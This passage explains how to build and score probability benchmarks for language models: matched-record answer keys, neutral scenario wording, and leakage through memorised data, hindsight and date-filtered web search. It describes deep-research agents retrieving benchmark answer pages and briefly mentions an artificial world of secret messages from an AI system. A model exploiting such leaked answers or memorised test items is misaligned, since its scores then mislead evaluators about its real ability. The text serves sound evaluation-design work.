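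A Bayesian network divides the problem into smaller tables, one for each variable. Arrows connect the variables, and each table gives a variable's recorded frequencies for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Software combines the tables into a probability for the features in the scenario, averaging over any that the scenario leaves out. Yamin and colleagues computed their final figures this way.

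Their heart network has 20 variables and 121 arrows. Four demographic variables and four results from an electrocardiogram (ECG) point to each of 11 heart findings, such as a leaking valve, and those findings point to the diagnosis. Even these tables are large, because the eight variables have 2,304 possible combinations. If 100,000 patient encounters were spread evenly across them, each combination would have only about 43.

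The network also makes an assumption wherever it leaves out an arrow. No arrow connects any of the 11 findings to another, so the network treats them as unrelated among patients with the same demographics and ECG results. Suppose two findings each affect 20% of such patients, and either one counts as disease. If the findings are unrelated, 36% of the patients have at least one. If they tend to occur together, and 12% of patients have both, the correct figure is 28%. The answer key would then be 8 percentage points too high, even if every table came from millions of records.

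In the diabetes network, Yamin and colleagues list arrows between diabetes and eight other variables, including body mass and general health but not exercise. Exercise can therefore affect the 58-year-old's key only through other variables, such as difficulty walking. If exercise is also related to diabetes in some other way, the network's figures will leave out part of the difference between women who exercise and women who don't. The designer can check for this with exact matching, by comparing the network's figure with the plain share for combinations that have many records. A consistent gap would suggest a missing arrow.

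Different ways of pooling the same records can also change how well a model appears to perform. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models tables of invented past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. Only the number of features present mattered, although they did not tell the models this. If the new case had two of the five features, they pooled the 50 past cases with exactly two features, whichever two those were, to get the correct answer. Five features form ten possible pairs, so on average only about five past cases had the same two features as the new one.

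Sun and colleagues then calculated a second answer key from the cases with exactly the same features. Against this key, the models lost less through inaccurate probabilities in the settings tested. The models may have been counting exact matches, which is reasonable without knowing the rule. The first key is still correct for that world because its rule generated the data. With real records nobody knows the rule, so a designer who uses a fitted model should also score the answers against exactly matching records wherever there are enough of them. If the ranking changes, then the ranking depends on the fitted model's assumptions.

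### Text embeddings

Some records, such as emergency-department notes, are mostly free text and have no table of features to match on. A designer can convert the scenario and the records into embeddings, as the German triage study did to form its clusters, and use the most similar records as neighbours. This assumes that texts with similar meanings describe cases with similar outcomes. But an embedding reflects everything in the text, including its style and details irrelevant to the outcome. Two notes that differ only in whether the patient has "a history of stroke" or "no history of stroke" may have very similar embeddings even though the patients' risks are very different. Embeddings also typically contain hundreds of numbers or more, so the closest record may not be close in the ways that matter.

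To check the matches, the designer can read a sample of the retrieved records and count how many agree with the scenario on each matching variable. If a third of the "neighbours" of a woman with high blood pressure don't have it, their average is not an estimate for her. It is safer to use embeddings only for a broad first search, then extract the matching variables from the retrieved texts and match on those.

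### How errors in the key change the scores

Whichever method produced it, a key can be wrong in two ways. Write it as K = p + b + e, where p is the true probability, b is the bias, and e is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of v. For a forecast f, the squared error is:

(f − K)² = (f − p − b)² − 2(f − p − b)e + e²

Averaging over the noise removes the middle term and turns the last into v, so the expected squared error is (f − p − b)² + v. The noise adds v to every forecast's expected score, but the bias changes the forecast with the lowest expected score from p to p + b.

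Suppose that the true rate for the 58-year-old is 20%, and that one model answers 20% and another 25%. The designer could score them against the 25% rate for the broader class, which ignores exercise and self-rated health, against an unbiased key from 100 records, or against what happened to one real woman. Lower scores are better:

| Key | Expected score for 20% | Expected score for 25% | Items needed to rank them correctly |
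|---|---|---|---|
| Broader class, 25% | 0.0025 | 0 | No number is enough |
| Unbiased, from 100 records | 0.0016 | 0.0041 | About 10 |
| One realised outcome | 0.1600 | 0.1625 | About 1,000 |

The broader class always ranks the wrong answer first. The unbiased key ranks the answers correctly on average, but about 26% of the time a single such key will land above the 22.5% midpoint and rank the wrong model first.

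The last column gives the number of similar items at which the better model's average lead reaches two standard errors. For both unbiased keys, the expected lead is 0.0025 per item. With realised outcomes, the lead varies between items with a standard deviation of 2 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.04, where 0.05 is the gap between the forecasts and 0.4 is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 20%. The standard error over n items is 0.04/√n, and the expected lead is twice that when n is 1,024. A key from 100 records has a tenth of the noise, so it takes about a hundredth as many items.

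Ten answer keys built from 100 records each use 1,000 records, as many as scoring 1,000 outcomes separately. Matching therefore extracts no more information from the data. It avoids asking a model 1,000 questions and allows invented scenarios, but it risks bias. Designers who can use real cases may not need to take that risk. Cruz and colleagues scored models on 160,000 real people. If those cases were like the ones here, that would be enough to put a lead of 0.0025 about 25 standard errors above zero.

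Noise does matter if the designer wants to measure the size of a model's errors, since even a perfect forecaster would score 0.0016 against the 100-record key. Subtracting K(1 − K)/(n − 1) from each score removes this excess on average. A single corrected score can be negative, so only the average over many items is worth reporting.

How much noise an answer key can contain depends on how accurate the tested models are. Renda and colleagues compared models' estimates with estimates from small random samples of records. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, beat an estimate from five records on 74% of the health figures, but beat one from 30 records on only 38%. For a rate of 20%, the standard error is 18 points with five records and 7 with 30, so a key based on 100 records would be precise enough to expose errors of that size. Testing a stronger model that is usually within 3 points requires either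 much larger strata or many more items.

Blending a key with the rate for a broader class can make it less noisy, but the best single estimate is not always the best key for comparing models. With 100 records in the woman's own stratum, the most accurate blend gives 61% of the weight to that stratum and 39% to the broader class. This reduces the typical error from 4 points to 3.1 but introduces a bias of 2 points. If every item had the same bias, the designer would need about 80 items, instead of 10, to establish that 20% is a better answer than 25%.

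Biases tend to cancel in the ranking if they vary from item to item and are unrelated to how the models' answers differ. But broad classes raise the answer keys for low-risk people and lower them for high-risk people, so a test built entirely from broad classes would favour models whose answers stay too close to the average.

Some tests score decisions instead of probabilities, so a bias in the answer key matters only if it changes the correct decision. Sun and colleagues used nine sets of costs, under which the correct action changes at probabilities of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. A key of 27% instead of 22% would not change any of the correct actions, but a key of 32% instead of 27% would change the one with the 30% threshold.

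### Scoring against an interval

A designer may publish a range instead of a single figure. Under one rule, a forecast inside the range scores zero, and a forecast outside it scores the squared distance to the nearer end. If 20 of 100 records are positive, the usual 95% interval is about 12–28%, so forecasts of 20% and 25% both score zero. Over repeated samples of 100 from the same population, the interval would include 25% nearly three-quarters of the time, so the two forecasts would tie on most items. Squared error against the single figure counts small differences that are lost under this rule.

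The rule also does not reward a model for reporting its exact estimate. If that estimate is 14%, an answer of 20% gets the same score as long as both are inside the range. Interval scoring is adequate for finding gross errors, such as those in the practitioners' estimates of cancer risk.

A range is more useful when it reflects uncertainty that more records wouldn't remove. The woman's answer key ranged from 19% to 22%, depending on the choice of age band and survey years. A forecast of 25% therefore has a squared error between 0.0009 and 0.0036.

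Models can give ranges too. Renda and colleagues asked for a full probability distribution for each figure and scored it as if the recorded figure were exact. When the key is noisy, this can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model correctly estimates that its uncertainty about a rate has a standard deviation of 3 points. Its 90% interval extends 4.9 points either side of its estimate and will contain the true rate 90% of the time. But if the key has a standard error of 4 points, the interval will contain the key only 68% of the time. The designer can correct for this by adding the two variances (3² + 4² = 5²), which widens the interval to 8.2 points either side.

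### Testing the matching on held-out records

The scoring formula doesn't tell the designer how large the bias is. One way to estimate it is to treat real people as if they were scenarios:

1. Set aside a random sample of the records before doing any matching.
2. Hide their outcomes and keep only the features that a scenario would state.
3. Match each person to the remaining records by exactly the method planned for the scenarios.
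4. Divide these people into groups, and compare the average matched frequency in each group with the share who had the event.

If the matched frequencies in a group average 25% but only 20% of its members have diabetes, the bias is about 5 points. At rates near 20%, detecting a 5-point bias at two standard errors takes about 256 people, a 2-point bias takes 1,600, and a 1-point bias takes 6,400. Noise in the matched frequencies raises these numbers slightly.

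The choice of groups in the last step can hide a bias completely. Suppose the method assigns a 25% chance of diabetes to every obese woman aged 55–64 with high blood pressure. If the designer groups people by their matched frequency, the result looks perfect, because 25% of these women do have diabetes. Grouping them by exercise and self-rated health shows that the figure is too high for women like the 58-year-old and too low for the rest. The designer should group people by the features the scenarios mention, and by the combinations the scenarios use most.

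The designer can use the same sample to compare two matching methods, calculating a Brier score for each by treating the matched frequencies as forecasts of the hidden outcomes. The unavoidable p(1 − p) part is the same for both, so, apart from chance, the method with the lower score has the smaller matching error. A designer who tries several methods, or several numbers of neighbours, should choose between them on one held-out sample and report the error on another, because the chosen method's score on the first will be slightly too low.

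The held-out records also shouldn't be related to the rest. The heart data that Yamin and colleagues used consists of patient encounters, so one patient could appear more than once, and all of a patient's encounters should go in the same set. If the scenarios are about the present and the records are a few years old, holding out the latest year is a better test than holding out a random sample.

A good result on held-out records still leaves some errors undetected. Held-out records have the same faults as the others, so if a survey misses undiagnosed diabetes, the matched frequencies and the held-out outcomes will both be too low, and the comparison won't reveal the error. The result also mainly reflects accuracy for typical people in the records, and invented scenarios are often less typical. The designer can measure how far each scenario is from its 100th-nearest record, then check the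 errors for held-out people who are about as far from theirs. If there are hardly any such people, the overall result is weak evidence of accuracy for that scenario.

The test cannot check answers for an invented combination of traits that appears in no record. For example, the survey may include no woman who has had a stroke, has serious difficulty walking, was in poor physical health for at least 21 of the last 30 days, and rates her health as excellent. Exact matching then gives no answer. Nearest neighbours and regression still produce a number, but there is no held-out person to check it against.

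A partial check is to delete every record of a combination that does occur, predict its outcome rate from the remaining records, and compare the prediction with the real rate. Repeating this for many combinations shows how well the method fills artificial gaps. Natural gaps may be different, because whatever makes a combination rare could also affect the outcome. If 250,000 randomly sampled people include nobody with the combination, it probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 83,000 of the population. It may not occur at all, in which case there is no true frequency to estimate for the answer key.

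Yamin et al. and Renda et al. avoided this problem by dropping combinations with too few records. A designer who wants to include very unusual cases can ask a panel of experts for the answer, or publish the regression's estimate as a prediction and leave it out of the main score.

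## Writing the scenario so that the answer still holds

Matching produces a number from a row of features, but the test-taker sees only a written scenario. The number is the right answer only if the scenario gives the same information as the row. Suppose the writer forgets to mention that the 58-year-old woman exercises and rates her own health as good. The right answer is then 25%, the rate for obese women of her age with high blood pressure, and an answer key of 20% is wrong. If the writer includes those details but adds that she is always thirsty, a classic symptom of diabetes, the right answer rises above 20%. The new figure can't be calculated from the survey, which had no question about thirst.

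### A company with a known chance of default

Dai and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a text preserves a probability, and built their October 2026 benchmark, ProbabilityBench, to meet them. Its three artificial worlds cover peer review, secret messages from an AI system, and companies that default on their debts. In each world, the designers choose a set of factors and how often each value occurs. One fixed rule turns the factors into an outcome, and another determines which factors the reader sees. Many combinations of unseen factors can fit the same description. The correct probability is the share of those combinations, weighted by how often they occur, that lead to the outcome.

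One credit-risk memo describes a healthcare company in a shrinking economy. The company has strong cash flow, little access to refinancing, moderate debt payments and plenty of room to adjust its operations. Interest rates will soon reset on 5.0% of its debt, and its three largest customers provide 80.7% of its revenue. The memo leaves out the company's cash reserve and how much debt falls due soon. A random adjustment, which no memo shows, also affects the outcome.

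Under the published rules, the visible facts leave this company with 3.5 units after its regular debt payments. It defaults if those 3.5 units, the reserve and the random adjustment add up to less than the debt falling due. The reserve is 1, 3 or 5 units, the debt due is 1, 3 or 6, and the adjustment is zero 76% of the time and never larger than 3 in either direction. The chance of default for each combination is:

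| Cash reserve | 1 unit of debt due (48% of companies) | 3 units due (27%) | 6 units due (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (45%) | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| 3 units (27%) | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 5 units (28%) | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The weighted average is 12.3%, which is the correct answer for the memo. If one more phrase in the memo described the company's cash reserve as small, only the top row would apply and the answer would be 25%. With a large reserve, the answer would be under 1%.

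Nobody could work out these rules from knowledge of real companies, so Dai and colleagues gave each of 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the exact probabilities for credit risk and secret messages, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest for peer review. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did worse on peer review with 50 examples than with none.

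Dai and colleagues also used the exact answers to test two nearest-neighbour methods for estimating how often even a perfect forecaster would make the wrong yes-or-no prediction. In the credit world, that rate is 2.6% when the memo shows all eight main factors. The estimates were often too high, even with 4,000 cases. Every case also has eight fields with no effect on the outcome, such as the number of employees, and removing them from the distance calculation reduced the error but did not eliminate it. This supports the earlier warning about sparse neighbours, but the methods did not estimate the probability for each memo, so the test doesn't show how wrong a key for one scenario would be. A designer could measure this by trying a matching method in such a world and comparing each matched frequency with the exact probability.

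### Two conditions on the text

The first condition is that the text gives no information about the outcome beyond what the visible features give. The writer may use only those features and, to vary the style, something unrelated to the case, such as its position in a list. The second condition is that a reader can recover every visible feature from the text.

Let X be the features, T the text and Y the outcome. Under the second condition, the text determines the features, so P(Y | T) = P(Y | T, X). Under the first, texts with the same features can differ only in style, which is unrelated to the outcome, so P(Y | T, X) = P(Y | X). Together the two conditions give P(Y | T) = P(Y | X), so the probability calculated from the features is correct for the text.

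Fixed templates meet both conditions. Dai and colleagues use one phrase for each value of a feature, and no phrase occurs inside another, so a simple program can recover the features by searching for the phrases. Numbers have fixed places and units, and the program rejects any that are repeated or out of range. The proof would also hold with several phrases for each value, chosen at random, as long as no two values shared a phrase. This would make the scenarios less monotonous.

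Dai and colleagues leave freer prose, such as text from a language model, to future work. A model might describe moderate debt payments as "manageable" in one memo and "significant" in another, so readers couldn't tell which level either word stood for. It might also add details. If the model is given only the features, these details can't reveal anything about the real outcome, so the first condition technically holds. But the reader doesn't know which details the model added. Someone who reads that the woman is always thirsty will reasonably raise their estimate, even though the thirst isn't in her record.

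An invented scenario therefore needs a stricter rule that excludes any fact, apart from the matched features, that would change how often the outcome occurs among real cases. Employee numbers are harmless in ProbabilityBench because its designers made them irrelevant. In a scenario about a real economy, they might matter, since large and small companies may default at different rates.

### Names, emphasis and silence

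Names and occupations often break this rule. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses studies that change one attribute of a hypothetical scenario to learn its effect. These studies assume that the change doesn't affect readers' beliefs about the background, but it often does. For example, calling a country "a democracy" changes people's beliefs about where the country is.

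Matched frequencies already account for some of the inferences readers make from a scenario. A reader who learns that the woman exercises may infer that she probably doesn't smoke. If exercise and smoking are related among the surveyed women, that inference is correct and the matched frequency reflects it. But details that the designer didn't match on can make the answer key wrong. Suppose the key is 20%, the diabetes rate among women who fit the matched description, and the writer adds that the woman is a retired nurse. If only 14% of the retired nurses who fit that description have diabetes, a reader who answers 14% is right about the scenario but loses marks.

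If the survey recorded occupation, the designer can match on it. Otherwise, the designer should delete it from the scenario. Adding more background is a weaker remedy, because Dafoe and colleagues found that it corrects readers' beliefs only about the details it specifies and closely related ones. Stating the nurse's income, for instance, might not stop readers from assuming that she has regular check-ups.

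A detail can also seem important just because the writer included it. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) considers the effect on attention when two groups read the same background but only one also reads about, say, corruption. The addition gives that group a fact and also draws its attention to the subject. Test designers can reduce this problem by giving the same features in the same order in every scenario, as the credit memos do. If every scenario mentions exercise, readers have less reason to take the mention as a sign that exercise matters in a particular one.

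Leaving a detail out causes the opposite problem. A reader who assumes that the text would have mentioned a diabetic parent will answer 14%, the earlier rate for women without one, and lose marks because the correct answer is 20%. It is better to include a general instruction that the description contains everything the survey recorded on the listed subjects, and that anything else should be treated as unknown, not as normal. Adding that nobody knows about her parents would draw attention to them.

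### Wording from someone who knew the outcome

Designers who adapt real cases often start from an account that somebody wrote after the case ended. Such an account can hint at the outcome without stating it. The European Court of Human Rights publishes two accounts of many of its cases. The earlier one summarises the applicant's version of events and lists questions for the government, often years before the ruling. The later one is the facts section of the final judgment. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, trained three text classifiers on each type of account and tested them on the same cases. Of the 540 cases from 2019, 58% ended in a finding that the state had violated someone's rights. The classifiers' accuracy was:

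| Classifier | Account from before the ruling | Account from after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, which uses short word sequences | 67% | 79% |
| H-BERT, a neural network | 65% | 92% |
| LEGAL-BERT, a neural network trained on legal texts | 61% | 90% |

The facts sections were slightly longer than the earlier accounts, but trimming them to the same length did not reduce the SVM's performance. Medvedeva and colleagues conclude that the ruling affects how the court describes the facts. Some of the gap must also come from the government's side of the case, which is real evidence and appears only in the facts sections. The cases from 2016 to 2018 showed a similar gap. In 2020 it disappeared because accuracy on the facts sections fell to between 56% and 62%, which the researchers could not explain.

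*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) forecast the outcomes of ordinary state and federal cases using only filings made before the outcome. Its forecasts were right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always choosing the most common of the three outcomes. The outcomes of comparable earlier cases were the most useful information, which is encouraging for anyone who builds answer keys by matching.

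A writer who is told to leave out the result can still give it away. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied UK employment tribunal claims, using summaries from a language model that was told to exclude outcomes. Legal experts still found wording that revealed the result in 289 of 1,128 claims (25.6%), sometimes as slight as "claimant failed to".

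Watson and colleagues then identified 200 suspicious three-word phrases among the 5,000 that their best simple classifier used. The full classifier scored 62.3 on a 100-point scale that weights wins, losses and other results equally. A classifier trained on only the 200 phrases scored 56.1, and law PhD students who read the same summaries scored about 51. The original classifier scored 61.6 when retrained without the 200 phrases.

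The small drop could mean that the summaries contain plenty of legitimate information, as the researchers believe, or that other hints remained after the masking. The list was also imprecise. It included "unauthorised deduction from", which may simply describe a type of wage claim, and two human reviewers agreed on only 73% of a sample of phrases.

Later edits can have the same effect. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected answers from a mathematics forum to predict which ones users had rated highly. Words such as "edit" and "added" predicted high ratings because people had edited their answers after the votes.

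A designer should therefore use an account written before the outcome, or give the writer only the list of features without the result. The list is safer than a narrative, but if the features come from a final judgment, hindsight may still have influenced which facts the judgment included.

### Invented details in a real case

A real record may not contain everything a reader wants to know. Nori, Daswani and colleagues faced this problem in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), when they built a Microsoft benchmark from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or model starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A separate model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and supplies the answers.

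Many requests were for tests that the published case did not mention. At first, the gatekeeper answered these with "Not Available", which revealed that the request departed from what the real doctors had done. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent results that fitted the case, without marking them as invented. Because the gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis, its invented results might reveal it. Physicians reviewed 508 replies, both real and invented, and flagged eight. After discussion, they judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

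This is good evidence that leaks are rare, but with no leaks found in 508 replies, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If a case involved 20 replies, about one case in nine could then contain a leak. A model might also use patterns that the reviewers would not recognise as clues.

*KlinikeBench* (2026), another medical test, uses 130 invented results that a language model wrote in advance. Every tested model that orders a given study receives the same result, and reviewers can read all the results before the test begins. The software also substitutes fixed values for missing vital signs. If a substituted value is normal, the scenario reports a normal pulse or temperature that the patient's record doesn't contain.

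Invented details are less likely to make the answer wrong when it is a diagnosis than when it is a probability. Doctors had already identified the disease of each patient in Nori's benchmark, so an extra test result consistent with that disease doesn't change the correct answer. But if a writer gives the 58-year-old a normal blood-sugar result, her chance of diabetes falls well below 20%, so the designer has to match on that result too or leave it out. Doctors choose tests because of what they suspect, so the gatekeeper could give away information by saying that a test was not done. Replying that the survey did not measure something is safer, because a survey normally asks everyone the same questions and a missing blood test is therefore not evidence about this particular woman.

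### Four checks on the finished text

The most basic check is to have someone who has not seen the original list of features fill in a form from the text and note any fact that has no place on the form. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) includes a prompt that does something similar for legal cases, with a fixed set of permitted values. For some fields, though, it collects only the features that are true, so "no" and "not mentioned" look the same. A designer's form should distinguish the two.

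A set of scenarios should pass only if it has no errors in the matching variables, since the writer can correct any that turn up. If the set is very large, the designer can check a random 300 scenarios. If none of them are faulty, the true share of faulty scenarios is probably below 1%. The German triage vignettes of Seidel and colleagues had about one fault per 95 question-and-answer pairs. At that rate, about 6% of scenarios with six features each would be affected.

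The second check is for slanted wording. *JANUS* (2026) pairs each sentence with its source fact, and a language model scores whether the sentence is more favourable to an institution's goal than a neutral statement of the fact would be (1), equally favourable (0) or less favourable (−1). A designer could use the same method with the outcome in place of the goal, then rewrite every sentence that doesn't score 0. A stronger test is possible when the scenarios come from real cases with known outcomes. A statistical model should predict held-out outcomes no better from the features and text together than from the features alone, because any improvement would mean the text had added information about the outcome.

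Next, the designer can give the same model the bare list of features and the prose, in separate conversations, and compare its answers. The question must take the same form in both, because Cruz and colleagues found that changing the form alone can change a model's probabilities. A sensible limit for the average shift is half the smallest difference between models that the test should detect. If the test should separate answers of 20% and 25%, the limit is 2.5 points, since a larger change in the right answer could reverse their order. Suppose the shifts vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 8 points. Over 100 scenarios, the standard error of the average is 0.8, so the observed average must be below about 0.9 points for the designer to be reasonably sure that the true average is under 2.5. Large shifts in opposite directions can cancel, so the designer should also reread the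 scenarios that moved most.

Finally, the designer should vary details that ought not to matter, such as the woman's name, her town or the order of the sentences, and apply the same limit to any shift in the model's answer. A larger shift may be the model's mistake or a fault in the key, and the designer can sometimes use the records to find out which. If women in her town have a different rate of diabetes, the designer should match on the town. If the rate is the same, the key is sound and the model has misjudged. If the survey didn't record the town, the designer should take it out of the scenario.

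## Keeping the answer from leaking to the model

A scenario can have a sound answer key and neutral wording and still be a bad test, if the model can get the answer without estimating anything. Leakage is any route to the answer other than the estimation or judgment that the designer wants to measure. Slanted wording is one such route. Five others depend on what the model already knows, what it can look up and how the designer picked the questions. Inventing the scenario closes only some of them:

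| Route | Real case with its own outcome | Invented scenario with a matched frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised record | The model saw this person's row in training | Mostly closed, because no row describes an invented person |
| Published rate | The model knows how common the outcome is | Open |
| Later events | The model learned what happened after the scenario's date | Closed for a single event, open for anything that changed the rate |
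| Search | The model finds the record or the answer online | Open, because it can find the dataset or the answer key |
| Question selection | The way the designer chose cases reveals the outcome | Open |

Suppose a model must estimate how likely an invented waiter in February 2020 is to lose his job by May. The model can't have memorized what happened to him, but if its training data covers the pandemic, it will give a much higher estimate than anyone could have justified in February. The matched frequency is based on what happened to real waiters that spring, so the model will score better for using hindsight.

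Selection can also reveal information about an invented case. Renda and colleagues dropped groups that were close to the overall figure. A model that had read this could improve its accuracy by moving its estimates further from that figure, in whichever direction the features suggested.

### Memorised records

To check whether a model has memorised a table, a tester can show it several consecutive rows from the middle of the file and ask for the next one, word for word. Nobody can guess the exact details of an unrelated person, so a model that keeps getting them right must have seen the file. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) ran this and similar tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models now long out of date. Both could reproduce the opening rows of all six popular datasets tested. The tests also found evidence that both had memorised rows from elsewhere in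 four of the datasets, including the *Titanic* passenger list.

Memorisation affected the models' scores. When the researchers changed a few digits or reworded the features, accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points on the memorised datasets but did not fall on new ones. The models showed no sign of having memorised a credit dataset that people must register to download, so even a simple barrier may help.

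A model that fails these tests may still have seen the data. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) found no memorised rows in three language models, but all three recognised the American Community Survey, the source of the Folktexts questions, from its column headings and first few rows. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as Bordt's, reports that models had learned how a dataset's features relate to one another even when they could recite only part of it. These relationships matter more than individual rows when the answer is a matched frequency, because a model that knows how obesity, exercise and diabetes are related has most of the answer, even if it remembers none of the 400 women in the group.

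### Hindsight in questions about the past

Designers who adapt real cases often run a backtest, asking a model about a past event as though it had not happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of questions can reveal the outcome. Suppose a tester in 2025 gives a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a yes by 2025. If the tester already knows the answer, it must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. The remedy is to keep a question only if the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test.

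Questions written from news reports after the fact have a different bias, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset of such questions included one about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions right. A designer who adapts records can avoid this bias by drawing them at random before looking at the outcomes.

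### When a search finds the answer

Hindsight is harder to exclude if the model can search the web. Testers usually set the search engine to return only pages from before the question's date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Searches with Google's date filter returned at least one page with strong later evidence for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that gave the answer outright for 41%. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

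Some pages had changed since their publication date. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023. Other pages were old articles with recent headlines beside them. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 mentioned no war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether one would begin by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave some of the pages to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.24 both with no pages and with clean pages, and 0.11 with pages that leaked heavily. The search had found a page with the answer for each of these questions, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

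Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measure how much of a forecast depends on later information. They split the model's written explanation into separate claims, check when each became public, and estimate its influence by rerunning the forecast with different combinations of claims. If three claims have influences of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the one with 0.15 is too recent, the leakage rate is 0.15/0.50 = 30%. For 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' training ended, the rates were:

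| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore later events | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Adding date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Also removing claims that are too recent | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Removing those claims made the Brier scores worse by only 0.003 to 0.015. However, the method can check only what the model writes, so it would miss a model that had memorized the outcome but gave other reasons for its forecast.

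A search can also find the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that run many searches before answering. One, Tongyi Deep Research, found pages containing the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions. It answered 98% of one large group of these questions correctly. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another exam set.

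On MedMCQA, Tongyi scored 72% without web search and 87% with it. Much of the gain probably came from looking up medical facts rather than from leakage, because Tongyi scored 90% on questions where its searches had turned up no sign of the benchmark. Those questions may have been easier, however. Comparing runs with and without search therefore shows how much searching helps, but someone has to read the search logs to find out why.

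### How much leakage inflates a score

The usual check for hindsight compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their cutoffs than on the full set. The paper attributes this drop partly to memorised cases and partly to outdated medical knowledge, but the scores don't show how much each contributed. By contrast, in *ORQA* (2026), which tests professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions with newer sources, though GPT-5.4 had only three such questions.

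Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that this is a general problem. They scored five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. A model legitimately knows more about the months just after its cutoff than about the following year, and this produces the same pattern as leakage. If a model's Brier score on older questions is 0.15, then judging by the scores alone, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1, and collecting more questions doesn't narrow the range.

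Their remedy is to add a comparison from outside the backtest, such as a similar model whose training ended before any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model scores 0.14 on older questions and 0.19 on newer ones (lower is better), while the comparison model scores 0.17 and 0.20. The tested model got worse by 0.05 and the comparison model by 0.03. The difference of 0.02 is the estimated leakage, and adding it to the tested model's score on the older questions gives an adjusted score of 0.16. This assumes that, without leakage, both models would have got worse by the same amount. A weak comparison model can break that assumption. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the comparison model, one leakage estimate rose to 0.055, although a better-matched model had shown no significant leakage.

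The other option is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same text, except that only one copy's news-style documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. The copy trained without the outcomes showed little jump. In the other, one document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents by 0.063.

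Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly reduce a model's measured error. Suppose a model would forecast 30% without that memory, and the event happened, for a squared error of 0.49. If the memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.12. The reduction is the same when the answer key is a matched frequency and a leak moves the model's estimate halfway towards it.

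Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among current and recent models. GPT-5.5's advantage over archived live forecasts fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124. This figure shouldn't be used directly as a correction, because the drop in the trained copies was about twice the average leakage. They found no significant drop at the cutoffs of three other leading models, but those comparisons could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.05 to 0.11.

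### Is knowing the rate leakage or skill?

Published rates are harder to classify as leaks or legitimate knowledge. A model may answer 15% for the 58-year-old woman by recalling the diabetes rate for women aged 55–64, but a good doctor would start from the same rate.

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, treat such knowledge as the skill being tested. In one of their examples, a 45-year-old non-smoking woman asks a model how likely she is to have diabetes. They tested models on ten US datasets on subjects such as health, income, education and crime. A score of 100 means that a model's probabilities are statistically indistinguishable from the data, and 0 means they are no better than an uninformed guess. If the guess is off by 30 points on average and the model by 18, the model scores 40.

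When asked directly for a probability, the best open-weight models averaged 41 on questions with one feature and 33 on questions with two to five. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a subset of the harder questions. But always giving the overall rate, regardless of the person's features, would have scored 46. Measured against that baseline, every model's score would have been close to zero.

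The models did best on the census survey and on arrests, degrees and occupations. The exact tables for the last three are online. Plečko and colleagues found no relation between scores and how familiar the questions seemed to the models, and concluded that memorised questions probably didn't matter much. The models may still have memorised the tables, since a model can memorise a table without training on questions about it.

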